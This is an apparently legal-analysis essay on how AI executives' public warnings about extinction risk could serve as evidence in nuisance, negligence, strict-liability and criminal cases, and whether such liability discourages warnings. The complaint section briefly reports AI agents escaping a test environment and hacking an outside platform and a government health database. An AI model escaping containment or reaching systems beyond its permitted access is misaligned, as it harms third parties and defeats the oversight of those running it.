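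Whether such laws can apply to an interview depends partly on whether it is commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less than political speech. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court let a man sue Nike over press releases, letters and advertisements in which it publicly answered criticism of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court considered whether a business was speaking to likely customers and making factual claims about its own products or operations. The parties settled after the US Supreme Court declined to decide the case.

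Under that test, an executive who tells a business magazine that his company's models have passed every safety test is probably engaged in commercial speech. When he tells a senator that AI in general might end humanity, he is taking part in a political debate, and his claim gives little information about what he sells. Chief executives often make both kinds of statement in one interview, and a court would then have to separate them.

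Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses that the FTC has sent Anthropic an investigative demand, which is a request for documents or answers, not an accusation. If the FTC found deception, it would usually start by ordering the company to stop, because the Supreme Court held in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that the agency can't obtain refunds for consumers through the type of lawsuit it mainly relies on. State attorneys general have more ways to obtain money, and Florida has already sued OpenAI.

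## The statements as evidence in lawsuits over AI development

An executive's warning about extinction can hurt the company in court even if the warning is lawful. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to stop them from building more capable AI. The groups say the companies are breaking the law by building systems they can't control. They don't object to the executives' warnings, but quote them to show that the companies know they can't control these systems.

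### The San Francisco complaint

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked an outside platform. It also lists smaller intrusions, including one into an Australian government health database, then turns to company leaders' statements.

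| Statement quoted | What it seems meant to show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015: AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world"; superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | OpenAI's chief executive has long known of the danger | He said both things before OpenAI existed, and the first was probably a joke |
| Altman, 2016: he "prep[s] for survival", partly in case AI attacks | He took the danger seriously enough to act on it | It concerns his private life, not OpenAI's models |
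| Dario Amodei, 2025: about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Anthropic considers the risk very high | He didn't define the bad outcome |
| Anthropic's amended prospectus, 2026: a catastrophe might exceed what the insurance industry can cover | Anthropic knows how large the harm could be | It gives no probability |
| Elon Musk, 2014 and 2023: "summoning the demon"; "civilization destruction" | SpaceX's chief executive foresees catastrophe | He gave no probability, and the first remark is much older than his AI company |
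| A Google DeepMind paper, 2025: harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | Google's own researchers foresee catastrophe | Researchers often describe a danger in order to prevent it |
| Mark Zuckerberg, undated: concerns include keeping human control over superintelligence | Meta recognises that it could lose control | He names a concern without calling it likely |

The plaintiffs write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to devastation, including the death of every human being. The only odds in the table are Amodei's, and he wasn't estimating the chance that everyone dies. The plaintiffs also say that his 25% figure includes a large-scale biological attack, but defence lawyers will notice that their source is a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the figure. In the opening paragraphs, the plaintiffs quote two remarks by Musk but leave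 out his "20% chance of annihilation", which is closer to what they allege.

Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* also mentions David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who described the risks of AI as worse than a nuclear meltdown.

Meta declined to comment on the case, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. No judge appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December.

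### From the warnings to an injunction

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, notes that the suit brings a single claim under this law, which rests on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. The argument runs as follows:

1. A court may forbid a business practice that breaks another law.
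2. California law forbids public nuisances.
3. Building and releasing AI systems that nobody can reliably control endangers the public's health, safety and property, and is therefore a public nuisance.
4. The court may order the companies to stop.

The plaintiffs have a second argument in case the judge doubts step 3. A practice can be unfair if it offends a public policy that legislators have adopted, even if it breaks no specific law. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists three policies that the plaintiffs rely on: developing frontier AI safely, keeping businesses from creating nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars an AI developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

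They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. Nagle adds that they want to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

The intrusions by AI agents are evidence of an existing nuisance, but on their own they would justify only a modest order, such as one keeping agents off the internet during tests. A freeze makes sense only if the danger is too large for such orders to address, and the plaintiffs need the executives' warnings to show that.

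Private plaintiffs can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and a judge decides the case without a jury. Plaintiffs who rely on the quotations therefore have to persuade someone who is used to asking exactly what a speaker meant.

### Florida, the eight states and earlier suits

Florida's case is about ChatGPT as people use it now. James Uthmeier, the state's Attorney General, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they promoted ChatGPT as safe although it had helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted minors. According to the privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is asking the court to find that OpenAI has created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care to consumers.

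Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable for "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The state means the risk to ChatGPT's users and to the people some of them attack, not the risk of extinction. It quotes no extinction estimate in its summary of the case or its account of OpenAI's advertising.

In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times, which doesn't link it to any extinction estimate. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and preferred industry-wide rules to rules for one company. If the judge asks why a case about a chatbot's safety claims should restrict models that don't exist yet, the state will need evidence about future dangers, and Altman's warnings are an obvious source.

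The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also seek a remedy that doesn't match their complaint. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties, but they also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. People who worry about extinction have asked for much the same restriction, but the reported allegations concern present harm and don't include executives' extinction estimates.

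In June 2023, sixteen anonymous people sued OpenAI and Microsoft, mainly over the use of personal data to train ChatGPT. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that the plaintiffs quoted Altman's "end of the world" remark to show disregard for risk and asked for a temporary freeze on commercial development. No court appears to have granted the freeze. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) included a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, so the November 2026 theory is less new than its supporters suggest.

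A resident of Hawaii then asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it was safe. In his Scientific American essay, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he describes his claims, including defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. He concedes that Altman was probably joking in 2015, but he also cites Altman's signature on the 2023 extinction statement. The signature is much better evidence because Altman was running OpenAI by then and plainly meant what he signed.

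### When a statement counts against the company

Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that what it says is true, because nobody can question the speaker about it in the witness box. The main way around this rule is a party admission, which is a litigant's own statement. His opponent may use it against him because he can't reasonably object that he had no chance to question himself.

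A company speaks only through people, so courts have to decide whose words count as the company's own. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(D) allows an employee's statement as evidence against the company if the employee made it while employed there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job, even if the company didn't authorise the statement.

California's rule is stricter than the federal one. Under section 1222 of its Evidence Code, the speaker must have had authority to make statements on the subject for the company. In O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics of America (1997), an age discrimination case, a California appeals court treated remarks by high-ranking executives as the company's own because of their positions. A chief executive therefore needs no written permission to speak for his company, but an ordinary employee's remarks are usually inadmissible under this rule. California's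 rule applies to the San Francisco suit because that suit is in state court. Florida's rule resembles the federal one.

| Statement | Offered against | Federal rule | California rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 25%, 2025 | Anthropic | Admissible | Admissible |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Anthropic | Admissible | Admissible |
| Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", 2026 | Anthropic | Probably admissible, because he leads research on the subject | Doubtful, unless he had authority to speak for Anthropic |
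| Jacob Coxon's posts, 2026 | Anthropic | Probably not admissible, because he had apparently left | Not admissible |
| Altman's "end of the world", 2015 | OpenAI | Not admissible, because OpenAI didn't exist | Not admissible |
| The same remark | Altman personally | Admissible | Admissible |

Hubinger's words "I personally think" would do little to protect Anthropic in federal court, where an employee's personal view of his own work still counts against his employer. They would help Anthropic more in California, because they suggest that he was speaking only for himself. Altman's 2015 remark is weakest as evidence in San Francisco, where he isn't a defendant, and would be easier to use in Florida, where he is.

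A company can also adopt someone else's statement as its own. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A former employee's post isn't an admission by the company, but Altman publicly replied, "he's right we have a lot more to do". A judge could find that Altman had accepted at least part of the criticism. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about the effect of the model GPT-4o on a user in crisis, quotes the exchange to show that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. Hubinger similarly wrote that Coxon was correct, but he could adopt Coxon's words for Anthropic only if he could speak for the company.

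Hearsay rules matter less if the plaintiffs want to prove only what a company knew. A letter warning a factory owner about a cracked boiler shows that he was warned, whether or not the boiler was cracked. Similarly, a court might accept Coxon's posts as proof that Anthropic's leaders had heard his concerns by September 2026, but not as proof that they were justified.

One company's admission is also not evidence against its competitors. The plaintiffs can't use Amodei's 25% estimate to prove what Zuckerberg thinks. Their case against Meta has to rely on Zuckerberg's much milder statements, internal documents or the state of scientific knowledge.

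The First Amendment wouldn't keep the quotations out of evidence. In Wisconsin v. Mitchell (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's protected speech as evidence of his motive or intent, and civil courts allow the same use. A judge can still exclude a quotation if its tendency to inflame a jury outweighs its value as evidence. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept Stuart Russell's testimony about extinction out of Musk's trial against OpenAI because it had little to do with the dispute. Extinction is far more relevant to the San Francisco suit, which has no jury.

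### What an admission can prove

Once admitted into evidence, a chief executive's public warning of disaster is strong proof that the company knew of the risk. It also helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable, which a negligence claim requires.

The harm that the executive foresaw should resemble the harm that happened. Suppose a hospital sues because an AI agent deleted its patient records. Amodei's 25% estimate would be weak evidence that Anthropic foresaw the deletion, since he was talking about the fate of civilisation. An engineer's email saying "this agent deletes files when it runs out of storage" would be much stronger evidence. In the Lines case, Tech Justice Law uses this narrower kind of evidence, alleging that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week.

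A warning also helps to prove recklessness, because it shows that the speaker was conscious of the risk. Whether the speaker disregarded that risk depends on what he or she did next. The companies can point out that OpenAI paused training, Anthropic pays for alignment research, and both chief executives have asked for slower development. The plaintiffs will answer that the companies kept building AI anyway.

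A finding of recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a manager with real power over policy engaged in such conduct or approved it. This is another reason a chief executive's statement is more useful to a claimant than a researcher's.

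The best-known example is Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981). A Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the available fixes cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced sum.

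Ford's managers knew from the Pinto tests of a specific fault and a cheap way to fix it, but they neglected the fix. An AI executive who gives a probability of catastrophe does not show knowledge of either. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence suggests that no fix is known yet.

An executive's warning can't prove causation. If a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, the family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, and an executive's views on superintelligence have no bearing on that. An admission also can't prove that the number is right. A court may accept Amodei's 25% as evidence, but he could explain that he was guessing, and other scientists could testify that the figure is too high or too low. An out-of-court admission isn't binding, unlike a concession in a company's formal court papers.

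### Weighing a precaution against its cost

Negligence law doesn't require people to remove every risk they know about. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank, Judge Learned Hand wrote the test as a formula. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens.

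Extinction makes L enormous. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US regulators use, the loss is $80 quadrillion, without counting anyone born later. A precaution that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million is then worth

0.000001 × $80 quadrillion = $80 billion

P has to be the reduction in risk that the omitted precaution would have brought. If P were p(doom) itself, a p(doom) of 10% would give an expected loss of $8 quadrillion, about 70 times the world's annual output. Any precaution that cost less than that would be compulsory, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk.

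A higher estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't mean that a company could reduce that chance by more. Suppose one executive puts the chance at 25%, but nothing his company could do would change it because others would build the same system at the same time. The formula doesn't require him to spend anything. Another executive puts the chance at 0.1%, and better containment at her company would remove a tenth of that. This precaution reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000 and is worth $8 trillion, so under the formula she is careless if she leaves it out, even though her estimate is much lower.

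A precaution can be worth its cost even if it reduces the risk of extinction very slightly, which helps the plaintiffs. A month of extra testing that costs a company $2 billion is worth doing if it lowers that risk by just 1 in 40 million. But the plaintiffs would still need evidence of the reduction, and no executive appears to have said in public how much any particular precaution would reduce the risk. A memo in which a safety team estimated the effect of a safeguard, with a manager's note rejecting the safeguard as too expensive, would be far more damaging than a p(doom).

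The burden also includes harm to other people. If a month's delay to medical research costs 10,000 lives, that adds $100 billion to the burden at the same value per life, and to be justified the testing must then lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 800,000. That is still a small reduction, but nobody can measure it. Judges and juries rarely do this calculation explicitly, and many would refuse to decide a case on a tiny, unmeasurable probability just because the loss is so large.

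Another weakness of the formula as a deterrent is that Anthropic could never pay for the loss. At its offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifty-thousandth of $80 quadrillion.

### The lead paint case

The best California precedent for the plaintiffs is People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company (2017). Ten cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, which was still poisoning children in old houses. The trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make the houses safe. The appeals court upheld their liability but limited it to houses built before 1951, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

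The lead paint makers were liable because they, or the companies they had taken over, had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Making it was not enough. The court relied on evidence about what they knew as far back as 1900. Lawyers had to find that evidence in old company publications, while the San Francisco plaintiffs can get the same kind of evidence from podcasts.

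ConAgra also helps plaintiffs when several companies contributed to the same harm. Each paint company argued that nobody could say whose paint was on which wall. The court held that each company's promotion only had to be a substantial factor in creating the problem. An AI company therefore couldn't escape liability for a nuisance only because other companies had contributed to it.

The cases differ in two ways that favour the AI companies. The lead was already in the walls, whereas most of the harm the San Francisco plaintiffs fear hasn't happened. The judge also ordered the paint companies to pay for a clean-up decades after they had stopped selling the paint, so he did not have to shut down a working industry.

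Other courts have been less willing to extend nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law shouldn't cover the sale of lawful products. Mondaq's *Public Nuisance Claims Continue To Gain Traction In Plastics Litigation* describes a mixed result in a federal case in California. In September 2025 Judge Richard Seeborg let the Sierra Club's nuisance claim over plastic waste proceed against Exxon Mobil, although the group had cited only a handful of misleading statements. But he dismissed its Unfair Competition Law claim, with permission to amend it, because consumers, not Exxon, had dropped the litter.

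That decision doesn't bind the San Francisco court, but the AI companies will surely cite it, because the four groups have brought only the type of claim that failed there. The groups have a good answer for the hacking incidents, where no customer stood between the company and the harm, but a weaker one for bioweapons, which a customer would have to build.

AI executives have said publicly that their technology is dangerous, whereas Exxon allegedly misled people about recycling and the paint makers advertised a poison. Platkin has now argued both kinds of case. *New Jersey jumps on climate-litigation bandwagon*, in The Washington Times, reports that as the state's attorney general he sued five oil companies for allegedly hiding what they knew about climate change. The AI executives' openness is a good defence against a claim of concealment, but it also supplies proof that they knew of the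 danger, which the oil companies' critics had to look for in archives.

### Obstacles to a freeze

Private plaintiffs must first show standing, the right to bring a particular case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they have it only if they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The four groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report.

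That may well be enough for standing. In California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided the spending isn't just the cost of the lawsuit. Seeborg accepted a similar argument from the Sierra Club. Federal courts have been less receptive to such arguments since 2024, when the US Supreme Court said that an organisation can't establish standing simply by spending money. That gave the groups a good reason to sue in state court under state law.

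A bigger obstacle for plaintiffs is that the harm they fear most hasn't happened yet. Courts can forbid a nuisance before it happens, but they have traditionally required proof that the harm is highly probable. Under that rule, Amodei's 25% estimate helps Anthropic, because it means he thinks things will probably go well.

A concurring opinion in Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services (1981) proposes a better rule for the plaintiffs. In that case, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste before it had poisoned anyone. The majority thought the danger met the usual standard. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the standard was wrong. He argued that the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it should have to be. On his view, a 10% chance of killing everyone, and perhaps a much smaller one, would justify an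 order. His opinion isn't binding in California, but it is close to how most people think about danger, and a judge who wanted to rule for the plaintiffs could adopt his reasoning.

Ryan's approach makes the quality of the estimate much more important. A landfill's neighbours can call geologists who have measured how fast water moves through the soil, but the San Francisco plaintiffs would be offering personal degrees of belief. The defendants could respond by citing the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or by asking what any of the figures is based on.

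Even if a judge found a serious danger, she would have to ask whether a freeze would reduce it, since Chinese developers and American companies outside the lawsuit could carry on. A defendant could use this point to argue against an injunction, because a court weighs an injunction's benefits against the hardship it would cause. It is a weak defense to the nuisance claim itself, since a polluter isn't excused because a factory upstream also pollutes.

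In Boomer v. Atlantic Cement (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant stay open if it paid the neighbours whose land it was covering with dust. The dust was plainly a nuisance, but the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the neighbours' permanent losses came to $185,000. A court could use the same compromise for the losses from ordinary hacking, but not for extinction, because there would be no survivors to compensate.

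Judges also doubt that they are the right people to decide. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a nuisance case against oil companies in 2018 because climate change needed a solution "on a more vast scale" than a court could supply. An appeals court later set his ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds, so it has no authority now, but many judges share his reluctance. OpenAI similarly argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president.

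The order would also be hard to word, because a judge must tell the defendants clearly what they may not do, and "more capable than the current best model" isn't clear. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, or no better than the old one but ten times cheaper to run. An order for outside oversight, which Florida has requested, would be easier to write and enforce. A court that took the executives' warnings seriously would be more likely to order oversight of this kind than to stop five companies from building more capable models.

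### Strict liability

If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, it may be hard to say which precaution a company carelessly left out. Strict liability avoids this problem because the defendant must pay for the harm even if it was careful. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current definition, an activity qualifies if it isn't in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

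Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet is useful evidence on the first point. A company would have to argue either that careful development makes the system safe, which the claimant could answer by quoting Hubinger's admission, or that no amount of care would be enough, which would nearly concede strict liability.

The second point depends on whether a court describes the activity as using chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people do, or as training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. The example of blasting suggests the narrower description is right, since many people benefit from tunnels but few set off explosives.

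Courts treat few activities as dangerous enough for strict liability. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable, reasoning that negligence law was enough because careful handling would have prevented the leak. AI companies could make the same argument about their agents' intrusions, which better containment might have stopped. The argument would be much weaker for a system that its makers could not contain at all.

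Strict liability still requires someone to have suffered harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, tries to address this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that when an AI system does limited damage in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The company would then pay for the risk while there were still people to compensate. He would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for these awards and require developers to carry liability insurance.

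Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, for an expected loss of $80 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same fault. For the company to pay $80 billion on average, the court would have to award $800 billion after the smaller accident. A company that expected to pay that much would have a strong reason to find the fault before an accident happened.

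The Constitution may not allow Weil's award. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the accident did $1 billion of damage, Weil's award would be 800 times the compensation. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. In this case, nearly everybody is outside the lawsuit. A legislature might help by stating that the money is a charge for imposing a risk.

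Weil's proposal also requires the probability that one particular release would cause a catastrophe. An executive's p(doom) covers every system that anyone may build over years or decades, so a court couldn't simply use it as that probability. It might serve as a rough ceiling. An expert would then have to estimate how much of the total risk came from the model in question. Each change of one in ten million in that estimate would change the award by $80 billion, assuming the probability of the accident stayed at one in ten.

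### Criminal endangerment

Criminal law sometimes punishes people for creating a danger even if nobody gets hurt. Dean Baker relies on this when he compares Altman with a drunk driver. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that puts or may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, and many states have adopted a version of that rule. California has no general offence of this type, and its closest is the misdemeanour of maintaining a public nuisance.

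Section 220.2 of the Code covers "causing or risking catastrophe". Pennsylvania makes it a felony to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means, which include "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury". An AI system that can attack power grids might count as such a means, although the legislators who wrote the law were thinking of floods, poison gas and collapsing buildings.

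In Commonwealth v. Karetny (2005), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let a charge of risking a catastrophe go ahead against the owner of a Philadelphia pier and the operator of a nightclub on it. The pier fell into the Delaware River in May 2000 while the club was open, killing three women. Prosecutors said the two men had kept the pier open after warnings that it was about to collapse. The men's knowledge was central to the case, as an executive's would be, but they knew about one pier and a danger that was hours away.

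A prosecutor could use an executive's estimate to prove that the executive was aware of a risk. The prosecutor would still have to identify an act, such as training or releasing a particular model, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that it created a substantial risk at the time. Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low, which would help the defence. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and a jury might hesitate to call it that when the federal government openly encourages the work. Present harms are easier to prosecute. Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in planning a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

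### Protesters who quote executives

People accused of crimes can quote the executives too. Members of the group Stop AI, arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, said they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard. In November 2025 an investigator for the city's public defender went on stage during a public talk by Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify at their trial.

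The rule on party admissions doesn't help the protesters, because the state is prosecuting them and OpenAI isn't a party. They don't need that rule, though, because hearsay rules allow a protester to use Altman's words to explain her own belief, whether or not he was right. She can say, for example, "I believed the danger was real because the head of the company told me so."

In California, a defendant who claims necessity must show that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid, and believed on reasonable grounds that her act was necessary. Executives' warnings are good support for a reasonable belief in the danger, but much less support for the other requirements. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade isn't an emergency like a blizzard, and blocking a door for an afternoon is unlikely to prevent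 extinction.

Protesters who plead necessity usually lose because they had legal alternatives. In United States v. Schoon (1991), the defendants had disrupted a tax office over US policy in El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to allow the necessity defense for that kind of indirect protest, partly because protesters could always lobby Congress instead. Stop AI's members could reply that their protest was direct, since they were obstructing the work they considered dangerous. But prosecutors can now point to the San Francisco lawsuit as a lawful way to ask for the same thing, at least until a judge dismisses it.

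## Whether liability would discourage warnings

If an executive's warning can help someone sue his company, the company's lawyers have a reason to tell him to stop warning people. The public would then hear less about a danger that had not changed. The strength of the lawyers' reason depends on how courts treat the warning.

### Two executives with the same belief

Suppose two executives both think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. Their projects and safeguards are identical, but one gives her estimate in interviews and the other keeps quiet. Each project has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital network. A claimant has a 40% chance of proving carelessness. Each company's expected cost is therefore 0.1 × 0.4 × $1 billion, or $40 million.

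The table compares three possible rules using invented figures. In it, a law against the statement carries a $50 million fine, and quoting the interviews in court raises the claimant's chance of winning from 40% to 60%.

| Rule | Candid company | Silent company | Cost of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law punishes the statement | $90 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| Courts admit the statement as evidence | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
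| Courts look only at conduct | $40 million | $40 million | None |

US law is closest to the second rule, since an honest extinction estimate is lawful but a claimant can often quote it. The table makes silence look safer than it is, though, because companies have to hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. Suppose the silent executive's emails reveal his belief, and that a jury annoyed by his silence then gives the claimant an 80% chance of winning. If the probability that the emails come out is *q*, his company's expected cost is

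$40 million + *q* × $40 million

At *q* = 0.5 this equals the candid company's $60 million, so silence is cheaper only if the emails will probably stay hidden.

He could also avoid writing his belief down, or discourage his staff from studying the risk. Negligence law limits the benefit, because a company can be liable for a risk it didn't know about if a reasonably careful company would have known. But punitive damages usually depend on what the company actually knew, so ignorance could still save it money.

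The assumed rise to 60% is probably too large for a p(doom), because a p(doom) is weaker evidence than a specific warning such as "our agents can get past this firewall". Admitting statements as evidence therefore most discourages specific warnings, which are the ones a hospital could act on.

### Repairs, apologies and near misses

American evidence law already protects people who make repairs after an accident. If a shopkeeper mends a stair after a customer falls, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the customer from using the repair to prove that the shopkeeper was careless. One reason for the rule is that he might otherwise leave the stair broken. The customer can still show a photograph of the broken stair, and can cite the repair if the shopkeeper claims that the stair could not have been fixed.

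Nobody appears to have shown that the rule leads to more repairs. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version to strict liability claims over defective products. The court thought a mass producer would fix a defect anyway, to avoid further lawsuits and bad publicity. Federal courts do apply their version to such claims, which assumes that manufacturers might not fix a defect without the rule's protection.

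Researchers have studied medical apology laws more closely. Nearly 40 states keep some apologies by doctors out of evidence. Most protect only expressions of sympathy. California's law, for example, covers "I'm sorry you're in pain" after an accident but not "I made a mistake".

Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu reported in 2011 that these laws led to more resolved cases in the short run and lower payments for the most serious injuries. A 2019 study by Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi used an insurer's records on 90% of the US doctors in one specialty over eight years. It found that apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly operate, but changed little for surgeons.

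The extra lawsuits may have come from patients who learned of a mistake through an apology and could then prove it with other evidence. If so, doctors must have been apologising more, but neither study counted apologies.

The University of Michigan's hospitals became more open without such a law. From 2001 they told patients about errors and offered compensation where care had been poor. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not account for the whole decline.

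Aviation has the best example of protecting people who disclose their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection excludes crimes and accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A comparable scheme for AI would protect an engineer who promptly reported that a model had escaped its test environment, but it would not help an executive who gave a p(doom).

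### Tobacco and oil

In 1954 the main American cigarette companies published a "Frank Statement" saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. In 1963 the top lawyer at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. Seven tobacco chief executives told Congress in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the industry had defrauded the public for decades.

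Denial therefore cost the tobacco companies a lot of money in the end, but they had profited from cigarettes throughout. Their documents took about forty years to become public, and executives who expect to retire sooner than that have little reason to fear disclosure.

Fear of liability also made the companies less candid. James Mold, a scientist at the cigarette maker Liggett, testified that its lawyers had opposed selling a less carcinogenic cigarette because it would imply that the company's other brands were dangerous. But in 1997 Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer, as part of a settlement with a group of states that limited what it had to pay. The states got much more than a public statement in return, because Liggett also gave them documents and cooperation.

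Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in 2023 that 63–83% of the global warming projections Exxon's scientists made or relied on between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. New York sued Exxon, accusing it of misleading investors about the cost of climate rules, and lost in 2019. A claimant may fail to prove that anyone was misled even after a company's documents come out.

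Both industries had a strong commercial reason to deny the harm, because describing it honestly would have reduced sales. They would still have had that reason if honest statements had been inadmissible as evidence. Some AI executives, by contrast, talk openly about extinction, perhaps because the harm they describe lies in the future and customers keep buying.

### Employees who want to warn

An employee who gives a warning risks his job and shares as well as a lawsuit. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms.

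The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. The letter's proposals would have protected such a remark, but companies were not obliged to adopt them.

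The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, does bind frontier developers. They may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes shows a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

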